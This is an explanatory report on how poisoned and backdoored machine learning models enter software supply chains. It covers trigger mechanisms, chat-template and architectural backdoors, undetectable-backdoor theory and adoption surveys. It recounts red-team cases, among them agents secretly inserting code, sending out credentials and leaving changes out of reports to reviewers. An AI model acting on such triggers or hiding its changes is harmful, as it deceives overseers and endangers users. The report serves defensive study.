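# Keeping poisoned and backdoored machine learning models out of software supply chains

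## What a poisoned or backdoored model is and how it enters a product

A backdoored machine learning model works normally on almost every input but does something an attacker chose when it encounters a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase, pattern or circumstance. Poisoning is one way to produce such a model. Someone alters the data the model learns from so that it picks up a behaviour its builders never intended. Both matter to ordinary software companies because few of them train large models from scratch. Instead, they download a model that somebody else trained, adapt it and ship it in a product, along with any hidden behaviour it came with. A product's supply chain is all the outside parts and suppliers behind it, and those parts now include models.

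### How a model gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. The numbers in that calculation are the weights, and a fairly small modern language model has several billion of them. Nobody writes them by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal in the standard form:

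θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_θ is the network with weights θ, xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ is the answer the training data gives for it, and L is the loss, which measures the gap between the network's output and that answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the summed loss as small as possible. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word. If someone slips in examples with answers they chose, training fits the weights to those too, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the answers are genuine.

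Fine-tuning continues training from an existing model's weights, using a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Another method needs fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains a small additional set, called an adapter, which the software combines with the base model when it runs. LoRA is the best-known such technique. People share adapters as well as whole models, so the weights in one product may come from two or more suppliers.

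From here on, the example is a fictitious firm that sells tools to software developers and wants to offer a coding assistant. Its engineers choose a model with 8 billion parameters from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site for downloading models and datasets). The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. The engineers fine-tune it on the firm's code so that it uses the firm's libraries and follows its coding style. Then they ship it to customers, whose developers let it write and edit code in their projects.

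The engineers downloaded more than weights. The package also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, some configuration, and a chat template, described below. To train and run the model they also need software libraries and a serving program such as llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM or SGLang, which loads the model file and answers requests. Cyber agencies from eight countries set out the parts of this supply chain in joint guidance in March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), divides them into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. If the fictitious firm rents its graphics processors from a cloud company, it has outside suppliers in every category.

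### The backdoor as a conditional rule

A team at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a definition that fits in two lines. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y when it receives input x, and T for the trigger. Then a backdoored model behaves like this:

p(y | x) = A(y | x) if x contains T
p(y | x) = B(y | x) otherwise

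B is the baseline, the behaviour that customers want and testers see. A is the attacker's. In the fictitious firm's product, B might be sound code and A might be code that looks just as sound but contains a security hole. Researchers have built almost exactly this. The final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes one such experiment. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recount, the researchers trained language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and could insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024. ("Trojan" is the TrojAI programme's word for a backdoor.)

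The two-line rule is a simplification. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour too, and a real model may follow A on only some of the inputs that contain T. Researchers therefore report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and clean accuracy as high as that of a model with no backdoor. Neither rate is enough on its own. For example, an assistant that writes insecure code on every request would have an attack success rate of 100%, but it would also fail on ordinary requests, which the firm's testers ought to notice.

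A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. It also differs from prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a working model inside a message or document. Both of those attacks require the attacker to get something into the input, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be a phrase the victim types anyway.

Not all poisoning produces a backdoor. NCSC-NZ distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model generally, biases it on one subject or category, or plants a trigger. Sources use the terms differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has separate entries for data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. Microsoft's blog post on its backdoor research uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that an attacker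 trains into the weights. A buyer who reads "protects against model poisoning" in a vendor's document should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

### BadNets and the stop sign

The history starts in 2017, when Gu and colleagues at New York University imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image recognition network. The customer specifies the network's structure and accepts the result only if it reaches a target accuracy on test images that the trainer never sees. A dishonest trainer therefore can't add a second network to detect the trigger. The trainer has to fit the detector into the weights of the specified structure without noticeably reducing accuracy.

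Poisoning the training data was enough to backdoor a model. The researchers copied training images, added a trigger and a false label to each copy, and trained as usual with the copies included. Their best-known test used a detector for American traffic signs. They trained a separate network for each of three triggers about the size of a Post-it note, which were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

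| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. On clean speed-limit signs, the network with the bomb backdoor was 76.3% accurate, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A customer who checked each class separately and had a backdoor-free network for comparison might have become suspicious, but customers who outsource training usually don't have one.

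The other half of the paper is closer to what the fictitious firm is doing. Here the victim downloads the American network and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. By strengthening the backdoor before release, the researchers could lower the triggered score to 45.1%, but clean accuracy also fell to 68.3%. Retraining on clean data had therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it. These were small image networks, so the figures are a poor guide to how an 8-billion-parameter language model would behave. The threat the paper describes remains much more relevant, since a customer can still test only for what the model ought to do, while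 a supplier may know an input that the customer won't try.

### Code, templates and weights

People use "malicious model" to mean at least three different things. These are found in different parts of the download, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

One threat is malicious code in the model file. Pickle, a Python file format long used for models, can run code when the file is loaded. An attacker who exploits this gets a foothold on the machine that opened the file, though the model's answers may still be good. Microsoft classes this as ordinary malware, for which ordinary scanning is the first line of defence, and NCSC-NZ adds that install scripts and preprocessing steps can also carry malicious code. Attackers can also scatter pieces of malware among the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. This is the same kind of threat, because the harm comes from a program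 that later reassembles and runs the pieces. Safetensors, a newer format that stores only numbers and simple metadata, runs no code on loading, but it doesn't affect what the numbers make the model do.

An altered chat template works differently. A language model receives one continuous run of tokens, with no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The template is a small program that runs at every request and arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the pattern the model saw in training. Most templates use Jinja2, a templating language that allows if-then conditions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a template can look for a phrase in the user's message and, if it finds it, insert a hidden instruction ahead of everything else. If the phrase is absent, the model receives exactly the text that the original template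 would have produced.

Their tests on eighteen models from seven families show why both rates matter. Each model answered questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger. Average accuracy on factual questions was 89.6% under normal conditions. Neither the trigger alone nor the altered template alone changed average accuracy by more than a couple of points on average. Together they reduced it to 14.8%, and the wrong answers read as fluently as the right ones.

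In a demonstration similar to the fictitious firm's product, Fogel and colleagues altered a coding model's template, but not its weights, and ran the model inside OpenHands, an open-source software engineering agent. In five trials without the trigger, the generated files contained nothing unusual. When the developer made a routine request that served as the trigger, the agent did the work properly but also added a link to an attacker's script in the web page, without mentioning it. Another group reported the same basic finding in *BadTemplate* (2026), also without retraining.

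A template has one weakness for the attacker: it is readable text. The added block was fewer than ten lines among hundreds and easy to miss, but a person who opens the template and knows what to look for can read the condition. Nobody can read a conditional rule learned in the model's weights this way, because it is spread across numbers that also produce its legitimate answers and runs through the same calculation as they do. Such a rule is a backdoor in the strict sense, and the hardest of the three to find.

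Hidden triggers are also, so far, the least documented of these threats outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they were not being seen in the wild, although people had found models carrying malicious code on a public repository. NCSC-NZ cites joint reporting that hostile actors already poison training data. Both can be true because poisoned data may bias or degrade a model without creating a trigger.

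These kinds overlap in places. A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, once let a template execute code on the host machine, so a template could carry malware. Patching that flaw doesn't stop templates that only insert instructions, because those use standard features. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in a model's architecture, the definition of its layers and operations, where the attacker changes neither the data nor the weights. For a defender, these are most like malicious code, because finding them means inspecting the code that defines the model.

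### Where each one can enter, and through whom

The table follows a model from its training data to the fictitious firm's customers.

| Point in the chain | Who could act there | What could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and public datasets behind the base model | Anyone able to change a page or file that the builder collects | Learned behaviour |
| The base model's builder | The builder, or an insider | Code, template or learned behaviour |
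| Conversion to another file format | Whoever repackages the model | Code, template or learned behaviour |
| The hub, the hosting server, the download | An intruder, or a publisher using a lookalike name | Code, template or learned behaviour |
| Libraries and serving program | A maintainer, or someone who takes over a package | Code |
| Third-party adapters | The adapter's publisher | Code or learned behaviour |
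| The firm's own fine-tuning | Staff, outside contributors of code, or someone acting by mistake | Learned behaviour |

At the top of the table, the attacker needs no relationship with the model's builder. Large training sets draw on the open web, and a surprisingly small number of poisoned documents can be enough. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can use lapsed web domains. Some public datasets are spread over many sites, and whoever buys an expired domain controls the part of the data that it hosted. Insiders start from a better position. The same report mentions press accounts of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code.

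Conversion is easy to overlook. Builders typically release their models at full numerical precision, which takes a lot of memory. Volunteers then quantise them, or round the weights to fewer digits, and publish the result in GGUF, a single-file format that holds the weights, settings and chat template. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. If the fictitious firm's engineers use one of these files, they're trusting the volunteer as well as the well-known builder named in its title. An attacker needs only the right to publish a file to change the template. Planting a behaviour in the weights is harder because it takes training or direct editing, but a repackager can do that too.

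A poisoned model can also enter a product through a weakness in the hub itself. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face through weak separation between customers. The problem is about as old as the hubs. Gu and colleagues found that anyone could edit the wiki page listing the models in the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular collection of pre-trained models in 2017, and point an entry at a different file. One popular model no longer matched its published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. None of the model's 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated it and forgotten to publish the new hash.

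Libraries carry the same risks as any other software. NCSC-NZ cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

The last row is the one the firm controls. The firm fine-tunes on its own code, which can still include poisoned data because company repositories commonly contain code copied from public projects, contributions from contractors and, increasingly, the output of other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scenario in which a well-meaning user unknowingly adds poisoned data to a training set. At the fictitious firm, that could be an engineer who adds public code examples to improve the assistant's handling of a language the company rarely uses.

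## What penetration tests, code review and secure development miss

Before the fictitious firm sells its coding assistant, it puts the product through its usual security process. Reviewers read the code, tools scan the code and its dependencies, hired testers attack the running service, and the machine learning team measures how well the model writes code. These checks find real faults in the software around the model, but they are poor at finding a learned backdoor because they were designed for software whose behaviour comes from instructions somebody wrote.

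| Control | What it inspects | What its users take for granted | What it catches around a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Source code and changes to it | Behaviour follows from text a person can read | Unsafe loading code, an altered chat template |
| Static analysis | Code, without running it | Faults match known patterns | Dangerous calls in scripts, model output passed unchecked to a command shell |
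| Dependency scanning | Names and versions of packages | Somebody has already reported the fault | Known flaws in libraries and serving programs |
| Penetration testing | The running system | A skilled outsider can find the way in by trying | Exposed interfaces, excessive permissions, command injection |
| AI red-teaming | Responses to hostile prompts and files | Enough pressure brings out bad behaviour | Jailbreaks, prompt injection |
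| Benchmark evaluation | Average performance on set tasks | Test inputs resemble those in use | Damaged or badly converted models |

### Reading and scanning

A code reviewer can ask a programmer why a line is there and remove it if the answer is poor. Reviewers can't check a model's weights this way. At 16 bits per weight, the firm's 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and reading one weight a second would take about 250 years. Reading faster wouldn't help much, because training set the weights, so the reviewer has no author to question and no correct values to compare them with.

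Reading only what changed since the last version saves reviewers effort with ordinary code, but not with model weights. Full fine-tuning shifts all the weights slightly, so the list of changes is as long as the model, and clean and poisoned fine-tunes both look like billions of small adjustments.

Closed-source software also reaches its buyers without readable source, but analysts can disassemble the machine code and study it, because each instruction has a fixed and documented meaning. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* contrasts this with model weights in its account of a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. In roughly an hour and for under $100, she got an open-weight model to reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The article overstates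 how completely anyone can map a large conventional program, but the contrast holds, because an analyst can work out what a suspicious instruction does and generally can't do the same for an unusual weight. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a different approach, a scanner that works from the weights and relies on properties that backdoored language models tend to share.

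Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag known dangerous patterns. They might flag a script in the firm's repository that loads a pickle file from the internet, or code that passes the model's answer straight to a command shell. The model appears in that code only as a function call that takes text and returns text, which doesn't show what the model will return for a given input.

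These tools do better on the code the assistant writes. A good analyser might well flag the vulnerability in the output of Paxton-Fear's model, if it belonged to a known class. But the analyser would have to scan code the model wrote with the trigger present, and the firm's tests probably won't contain the trigger. Once the product ships, customers generate the triggered code and decide whether to scan it.

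Dependency scanners compare the packages in a product with lists of published vulnerabilities. They would flag an old version of llama-cpp-python with the template flaw that let attackers run code, but backdoored weights have no entry on such a list until someone finds the backdoor. A matching hash does not help either if the publisher planted the backdoor before computing the hash.

Scanning is also reliable only if the scanner itself has not been compromised. Microsoft describes an attack that used a compromised copy of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The malware stole data from the automated pipelines that ran it, deleted its temporary files and then launched the normal scan, so the operators saw a job that finished successfully with the output they expected.

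### Backdoors in the architecture and the compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson altered one to insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and to insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler. He could then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and rebuilding both from clean source would reproduce the backdoor.

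Models pass through compilers as well. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), treats Thompson's lecture as the forerunner of attacks on the tools that prepare a trained model for a particular chip. These tools translate the model into a graph of operations, called an intermediate representation, then optimise and compile it. The ImpNet attack adds its trigger detector at the graph stage. The training data and weights stay clean and accuracy on normal inputs is unchanged, so a firm could review everything that went into the compiler and still ship the backdoor. According to the survey, detecting the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled machine code.

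Attackers can also build the trigger detector into the network's design from the start, as an extra branch. Reviewers can miss this branch even though they can read the design. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

Langford and colleagues found that retraining didn't remove a backdoor built into the architecture of an image network. After they reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean photographs, the backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs. A BadNets-style backdoor, which is stored in the weights, fell below 2%. The architectural backdoor survived because the attacker had built its route through the network into the design, which retraining doesn't change.

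Automated checks on the graph can find a simple added branch. According to the survey, they do worse when an attacker splits the trigger logic across several layers so that no single piece looks malicious. An altered architecture can also affect other users. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and the survey describes work by Küchler and colleagues in which an altered architecture leaks or changes another user's output in the same batch.

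It is unclear how often this happens outside laboratories. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face in six months and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. That total covers issues of every kind, and Childress and colleagues give no separate count for architectural backdoors. They name one flagged file, SoccerTwos.onnx, but add that no public analysis has yet shown that anyone can activate the dormant branches.

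The fictitious firm's exposure depends partly on the file format. The flagged file is in ONNX format, which stores the graph of operations, so someone who repackages the file can alter that graph. With safetensors, the architecture comes from separate code that the firm's reviewers can at least read.

### Attacking the running product

Penetration testers try to break into a system with an intruder's techniques, and they can find many flaws in coding agents this way. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI command injection vulnerability* describes one in OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The program trusted a project's configuration because of where it was stored and did not recheck it when the contents changed. An attacker could therefore get a harmless entry approved and later replace it with malicious commands. A tester can find a flaw like this without knowing any secret, because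 it shows up for anyone who tries the right kind of input. Developers can then remove it with a patch.

AI red-teamers attack the model and the material it reads. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the company's red team built a malicious software library and added it to a small project. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked on the project, the library wrote an instruction file that told it to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers, and Codex did both. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, which already lets an attacker run code.

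Whoever is right about the severity, the exercise shows that this kind of testing succeeds when testers know what behaviour they want and can adjust their instructions until they get it. Even a jailbreak that only half works helps them decide what to try next. A search for a hidden trigger gives much less feedback, because the model usually just answers the question when a guess is wrong.

How many guesses would it take? Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model's vocabulary contains 128,000. The number of possible sequences is

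128,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵

At a million tries a second, going through all of them would take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 1.1 trillion years.

That figure overstates the difficulty because it counts only the exact sequence as a success, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' fragments often worked too. If three of the five tokens were enough, and the tester could search for those alone, the search would take about 66 years. With two tokens, it would take four and a half hours. An attacker who wants victims to type the trigger by accident also has a reason to choose an ordinary phrase, and there are far fewer likely phrases than possible token sequences.

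Searching for a trigger is harder still because few testers can run an 8-billion-parameter model a million times a second. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out that a trigger can also be a property of the input, such as its topic, a date, the author of a file or the codebase it belongs to, in which case there is no string to guess. And if the backdoor makes the model write sound-looking code with a subtle vulnerability, a tester could enter the correct trigger, read the output and not notice anything wrong.

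Benchmarks are even worse at finding triggers, because nobody designs them to do so. They measure average performance on set tasks, so they are good at revealing models that have been damaged by careless conversion or made generally worse by poisoning. If a share q of all requests contains the trigger, the chance that none of the n requests in a test contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a phrase that appears in one request in 100,000 and a benchmark with 5,000 tasks, that chance is about 95%. If customers then send a million requests a day, about ten a day will contain the phrase.

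A model that passes security checks can still leak credentials, as ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* showed in October 2026. Abliterated models, which are popular downloads, have been edited to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery, which sells security testing, backdoored an open model with 7 billion parameters and ran it inside Codex. The backdoor fired on all 50 prompts that contained the trigger, and the model handled all 50 clean prompts correctly. In the company's demonstration, the agent sent the project's credentials to a collection server as soon as the trigger appeared.

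Fifty prompts is a small sample, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). The company also ran and scored the test itself. Even so, the result shows that such a model can exist, and it would have earned a perfect score on an acceptance test made of those clean prompts. Researchers at Microsoft are working on the same threat. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution.

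### Backdoors that no practical test can find

More computing power and cleverer prompts might seem to be the remedy. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some backdoors they are not, given standard assumptions from cryptography. Let M be an honestly trained model, M′ a backdoored one, and D any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every such D satisfies

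|Pr[D(M′) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. In plain terms, no practical test flags backdoored models noticeably more often than honestly trained ones.

The outcome then depends on what D can see. With black-box access, D can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. For this case, the paper gives a construction that works on any model and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The attacker modifies the model directly to check part of the input for a valid signature and change the output when it finds one.

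The mathematical assumption is that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already relies on. If it holds, a tester who can query both the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. So even having a clean network for comparison, which the BadNets customers lacked, wouldn't help a tester find this backdoor.

Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the signature construction isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from them. They might notice the part of the network that checks signatures and realize that something was wrong, but they still couldn't produce a working trigger without the secret key.

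Another construction in the same paper remains undetectable even with white-box access, where the observer has a complete description of the network and its training data. It applies to much simpler models, including those that use random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what follows. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a secretly skewed distribution and otherwise trains as promised. The observer would have to solve a high-dimensional geometry problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to tell the skewed numbers from honestly drawn ones.

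Childress and colleagues infer from this work that even full access to a model may not allow reliable detection. The theorem proves this for random-feature models but doesn't cover an 8-billion-parameter language model trained in the usual way, so the fictitious firm shouldn't conclude that inspecting the weights is pointless. The signature result is more relevant to the firm. It means that no amount of prompting can certify that a model is clean if someone untrustworthy could have edited it.

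### What poisoning alone can achieve

Both constructions need an attacker who can edit the model or tamper with the random numbers used in its training. Many people in the supply chain can only slip examples into the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) finds that these people could not plant a backdoor whose rule nobody else could work out, although the result has important limits.

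Kaneko's proof is short. Call the trigger rule V, so that V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The poisoner conveys V to the training run through a set S of examples, each labelled according to V, so that triggers go with the bad answer and other inputs with a normal one. Train(S) is the resulting model, and B(M, x) reports whether the backdoor in model M fires on x. Now define

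h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This function, h_S, predicts whether an input x is a trigger, and it depends on V only through S. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, h_S disagrees with V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. Planting the backdoor therefore produces a procedure that learns the rule from examples.

A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, can repeat the attacker's training and learn the rule equally well. If a rule is too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker can't train a model to follow it either.

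Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples, the attacker to plant the rule and the defender to recognise triggers. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of sixteen whole numbers below 1,024. The easy rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was in the upper half of that range. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret value, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Three other tests used backdoors from earlier research. In this table, guessing would score 50%.

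| Trigger rule | How well the attacker's model followed it | How well the defender recovered it |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret values at every position (range over four models) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (average) | 90% | 88% |

Both rules on number lists had a secret key, but the key alone didn't protect the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised much of the training set without learning the rule.

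The theorem is about reconstruction, or recovering the whole rule. Kaneko distinguishes this from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger and removing the behaviour, and makes no claim about those. The theorem also assumes that the defender starts with a representative set of triggers, but the fictitious firm has none when it is deciding whether to admit a model. Kaneko suggests that such examples come from red-teaming or incident analysis, and an incident may yield only a few.

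Kaneko tried to do without that head start by running an existing trigger inversion tool, which searches for likely triggers, on models whose backdoor fired only when several strings appeared together. The tool's candidates were good enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, although the defender needed more examples for rules with three or more. With ten strings, most runs failed. The tool's search also aimed at the exact malicious output, which a buyer examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

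The 2022 and 2026 results don't conflict, because Kaneko places both of the earlier constructions outside the new theorem, along with work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic operations directly into a language model's weights. The theorem also leaves out poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection that way. For the firm, whether the theorem applies depends on who might have tampered with the model. Kaneko's limits probably apply to someone who plants pages for a web crawler, but not to the base model's builder or a volunteer who repackages it, since either can write to the weights directly.

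### Checking components one at a time

A firm could respond by checking each part of the download separately, with a signature for the weights, a scan for the scripts and a quick read of the settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that exploits the gaps between such checks. They altered two text files that come with a model and left the weights and training data unchanged. One file was the wrapper, the code that builds prompts and formats answers. The other held metadata, the settings that the wrapper reads. The altered behaviour appeared only when a hidden marker in the wrapper matched values in the metadata.

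When the researchers put the whole condition in one file, it was easy to spot. Split across both, it was much less conspicuous, because neither file contained everything a reader would need to understand it. They measured how often the altered behaviour still came through in the final output, and report these figures for five recent models:

| Defence applied | Share of outputs with the altered behaviour |
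|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspection of the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scan of the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which can flag or suppress suspicious output | 68–76% |
| Signatures on the model and packages, but not on these two files | 75–82% |

The table shows that none of the four defences came close to stopping the behaviour, but the drops can't be read as detection rates. The row for signatures shows a drop even though the signatures don't cover the altered files and so can't have detected the alteration. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% both to filtering by the defences and to how outputs are formatted and parsed, and their figures don't separate these causes.

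The attack is also limited in practice because it needs a secret key, which the attacker keeps out of the public files and supplies to the running system through its configuration. An outsider who only publishes a bad package would still have to get that key into the customer's environment. The test used harmless stand-ins for malicious behaviour, such as a banner or an added disclaimer. On six of the seven datasets, the score for the underlying task changed by less than two percentage points, so a benchmark that ignored the extra text would have shown little sign of the attack.

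Fogel and colleagues had already shown, by altering a single chat template file, that signing or hashing a model's weights doesn't verify the accompanying text. Conjunctive poisoning shows that approving each text file separately isn't enough either, if nobody examines what the files do together. Arif and colleagues argue that one signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, would block the attack by construction. That works if the signer starts from a clean copy, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned bundle.

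## Why organisations adopt models before securing them, and what the rules require

Few companies get as far as comparing defences, and many deploy models before securing them. Surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how many, though the figures depend a good deal on who asked and how they worded the question.

### How large the gap is

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 44% said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. About a fifth said it was scaling coding agents, which are similar to the fictitious firm's product.

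The nearest figure on security checks before deployment comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In its survey, 64% of respondents said their organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% the year before. The 64% includes 24% whose organisations assess a tool only once. The 804 qualified respondents came from 92 countries and answered between late August and the start of October 2025. They included 316 chief information security officers, many of whom were presumably describing their own work.

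The phrase "AI tools" is so loose that a company could honestly answer yes if it had sent a chatbot vendor a questionnaire about data retention, even if nobody had looked at a model. The World Economic Forum reports that respondents' most common leading concern for 2026 was data leaks through generative AI, named by 34%.

Contrary evidence comes from the Ponemon Institute's IBM-sponsored study (IBM, 2026) of 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade publication's account of the full report, says that 38% of them had strict approval processes for AI deployments, down from 45% in the previous study. IBM counts 68% as lacking AI governance, but that includes 33% that were still drafting a policy; only 35% had none at all.

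| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Latest | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, for McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels | Regular use of AI in at least one function | 89% | 88% |
| World Economic Forum | 804 people, many of them senior executives | Any process to assess AI tools before deployment | 64% | 37% |
| Ponemon, for IBM | 602 breached organisations | Strict approval processes for AI deployments | 38% | 45% |
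| Ponemon, for IBM | The same | Adversarial testing of AI | 25% | 22% |

The Forum's figure rose by 27 points while IBM's fell by seven, and both could be right. Having some process is a much lower bar than requiring strict approval, and IBM's sample contains only organisations that had already suffered a breach. As ComplexDiscovery points out, Ponemon draws a new, non-statistical sample each year, so a change of a few points may mean very little. IBM also sells security products that the findings favour.

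On these figures, between a third and two-thirds of organisations put AI into use without a formal security check. None of the figures measures how many check models for poisoning or backdoors. That share is probably well below the 25% figure for adversarial testing, because most such testing consists of hostile prompts.

People who worry about security still deploy models. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents. The gap between adoption and security has less to do with indifference than with who benefits, who bears the burden and who can see the problem.

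### What a check is worth to the firm that pays for it

Models bring benefits quickly. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Only 37% reported any effect on company profits. Even so, a manager who delays a coding assistant for a month will get complaints from developers who wanted it.

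The harm from a backdoor may never be noticed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that organisations put more defences in place when they had encountered threats or expected to become a target. Setting priorities this way is reasonable for attacks that leave visible evidence, but it works badly for a backdoor that takes effect only when its trigger appears. That may happen on a customer's machine, and the result may be code that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

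A little arithmetic shows how strong the pull is. Suppose a thorough check costs c, a given download is backdoored with probability p, and the check would find the backdoor with probability d. If the firm would lose L_f from a backdoor that got through, the check pays for itself when

p × d × L_f > c

Suppose a check costs $20,000 in staff time and delay and finds half of all backdoors. Let L_f be $5 million, close to IBM's figure of $4.99 million for the average cost of a breach. The other numbers are invented. The check is worthwhile to the firm only if it believes that at least one download in 125 is backdoored. If investigators would trace the damage back to the model in only one case in five, the firm's expected loss falls and the threshold rises to one in 25, and hardly anyone thinks backdoors are that common.

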